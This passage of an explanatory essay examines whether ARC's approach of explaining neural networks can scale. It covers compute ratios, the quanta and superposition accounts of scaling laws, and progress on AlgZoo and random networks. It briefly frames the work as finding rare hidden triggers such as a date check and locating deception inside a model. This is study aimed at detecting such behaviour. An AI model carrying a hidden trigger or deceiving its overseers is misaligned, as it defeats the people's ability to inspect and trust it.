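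Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. If a model grows a hundredfold and the data stay the same, training takes 100 times as much compute. If the compute needed for explanation grows with the square of the model's size, it rises 10,000-fold. So if explaining the original model took as much compute as training it, training and explaining the larger model takes 101 times as much compute as training it alone.

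But developers usually train larger models on more data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, both should increase in about the same proportion. Training compute then also grows with the square of the model's size, so an explanation whose compute grows that way still only doubles the total.

| Growth in the cost of explanation | Explanation cost ÷ training cost, same data | Explanation cost ÷ training cost, 100 times the data |
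|---|---|---|
| In proportion to training cost | 1 | 1 |
| With the square of model size | 100 | 1 |
| With the cube of model size | 10,000 | 100 |

The bet therefore depends on how fast the compute needed for explanation grows relative to the compute needed for training. Multiplying the compute for explanation by the size of the model would probably be too much, which is one reason ARC doesn't require estimators to verify their explanations.

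### What do larger networks have more of?

The cost of explaining a larger network also depends on what the extra weights do. Theories of scaling laws give different answers.

One explanation of why scale helps, often called the quanta hypothesis, is that networks learn many separate skills, starting with those they need most often, and larger networks have room for more. Suppose the i-th most needed skill is needed with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5. If a network has learned the first n skills, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so learning a hundred times as many skills cuts that loss to a tenth.

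This would suit ARC quite well. The explanation could have one entry for each skill the network learned, so its length would grow in proportion to the number of skills. But skills may interact, and a hundred times as many skills form about 10,000 times as many pairs. The presumption of independence lets an estimator ignore a pair until there is a reason to include it, but the search still has to find the pairs that matter, as well as the rare skills. In this example, the network needs the millionth skill only a billionth as often as the first. A search that begins with whatever reduces the loss most would reach that skill very late, and a check for the year 2032 could be even rarer.

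*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a different account, based on superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (such as words or concepts) than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a language model may have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions.

They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They controlled how much the features overlapped, which is called superposition, by adjusting weight decay, a training setting. With little superposition, a network stored the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how common the ignored features were, much as it depends on unlearned skills in the first account.

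With strong superposition, the networks stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between features. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlap between two typical directions is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. The loss fell in the same proportion for a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and found strong superposition and losses that fit the same rule.

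An explanation would have to account for all these overlaps. For example, storing 50,000 features in 4,000 dimensions takes 200 million numbers, but the features form about 1.25 billion pairs. An explanation that listed every overlap would be longer than the weights that produce them. If the overlaps behave like random noise, though, the estimator needs only their typical size. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for trained networks, treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part.

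This would fail if training had arranged some overlaps so that a particular combination of features set off another. Liu and colleagues point out that the arrangement isn't entirely random even in their small networks, because important features benefit from smaller overlaps. Their account also covers only how a network stores features, not the transformer layers that do most of the computing, where ARC would expect to find planning or deception.

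*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to the speed of learning. Without superposition, how fast the loss falls during training depends on the statistics of the data, and the paper argues that superposition affects this rate. A theory like this might help ARC estimate how much new structure its explaining algorithm must handle at each stage of training. But none of these theories identifies the skills or features a particular model has learned, so the algorithm would still have to find them.

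### How far the methods have got

The largest trained network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but Christiano writes of models with trillions of parameters.

| Network | Weights | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Trained AlgZoo network, lists of three | 32 | More or less understood |
| Trained AlgZoo network, lists of ten | 432 | Not explained |
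| Random network, width 256, four hidden layers | about 330,000 | Estimates beat sampling, but there is no learned structure to explain |
| Frontier language model | possibly trillions | None |

A trillion-parameter model is about 30 billion times larger than a 32-parameter one, so even a small difference in how fast explanation and training compute grow can become large. Suppose explaining a 32-parameter model takes as much compute as training it. If the ratio of explanation compute to training compute grew only as the tenth root of model size, explaining a trillion-parameter model would take 11 times as much compute as training it. If the ratio grew as the square root, explanation would take about 177,000 times as much.

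ARC explained a ten-parameter AlgZoo network with a method whose computation grows much faster than the network does. The method examines each region of inputs in which every neuron stays either on or off at each step. With two neurons and two steps, there are at most 16 on/off combinations, and ARC had to check only six regions. Sixteen neurons and ten steps allow up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations. The actual number of regions is smaller, but in much deeper networks, listing what happens in each one would still take far more bits than the weights, so ARC wouldn't count the list as a full explanation.

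A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have solved the 432-parameter network with software that also works on a 72-billion-parameter language model. The code is private. According to the commenter's summary, which a language model wrote, the calculated accuracy is 0.953019, which exactly matches the sampled accuracy. Even with a million samples, the sampled figure would typically be off by about 0.0002, so agreement to six decimals suggests that both figures came from the same samples.

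We have better evidence about how the required computation grows for random networks. When the width increases tenfold at a fixed depth, a network has 100 times as many weights. The faster version of Wu and colleagues' algorithm then takes about 1,000 times as long if it tracks third-order cumulants, but its squared error also falls about 1,000-fold. Sampling would need 100,000 times as much computation for the same improvement. So on wide random networks, the method becomes more competitive with sampling as width increases.

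Depth has the opposite effect. If width and depth both increase tenfold, running the network takes 1,000 times as long and the algorithm takes about 100,000 times as long. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the limit on the error depends on depth divided by width, so it would stay the same. The algorithm's running time relative to sampling would therefore rise by a factor of about 100.

These figures measure the compute needed to make an estimate when there is nothing to explain. The second bet is about the compute needed to find an explanation, and the only evidence on that from trained networks comes from a few that people analysed by hand. To measure how this compute grows with network size, ARC would need an algorithm that can explain trained networks of several sizes, and would then compare the algorithm's running time with the training time at each size.
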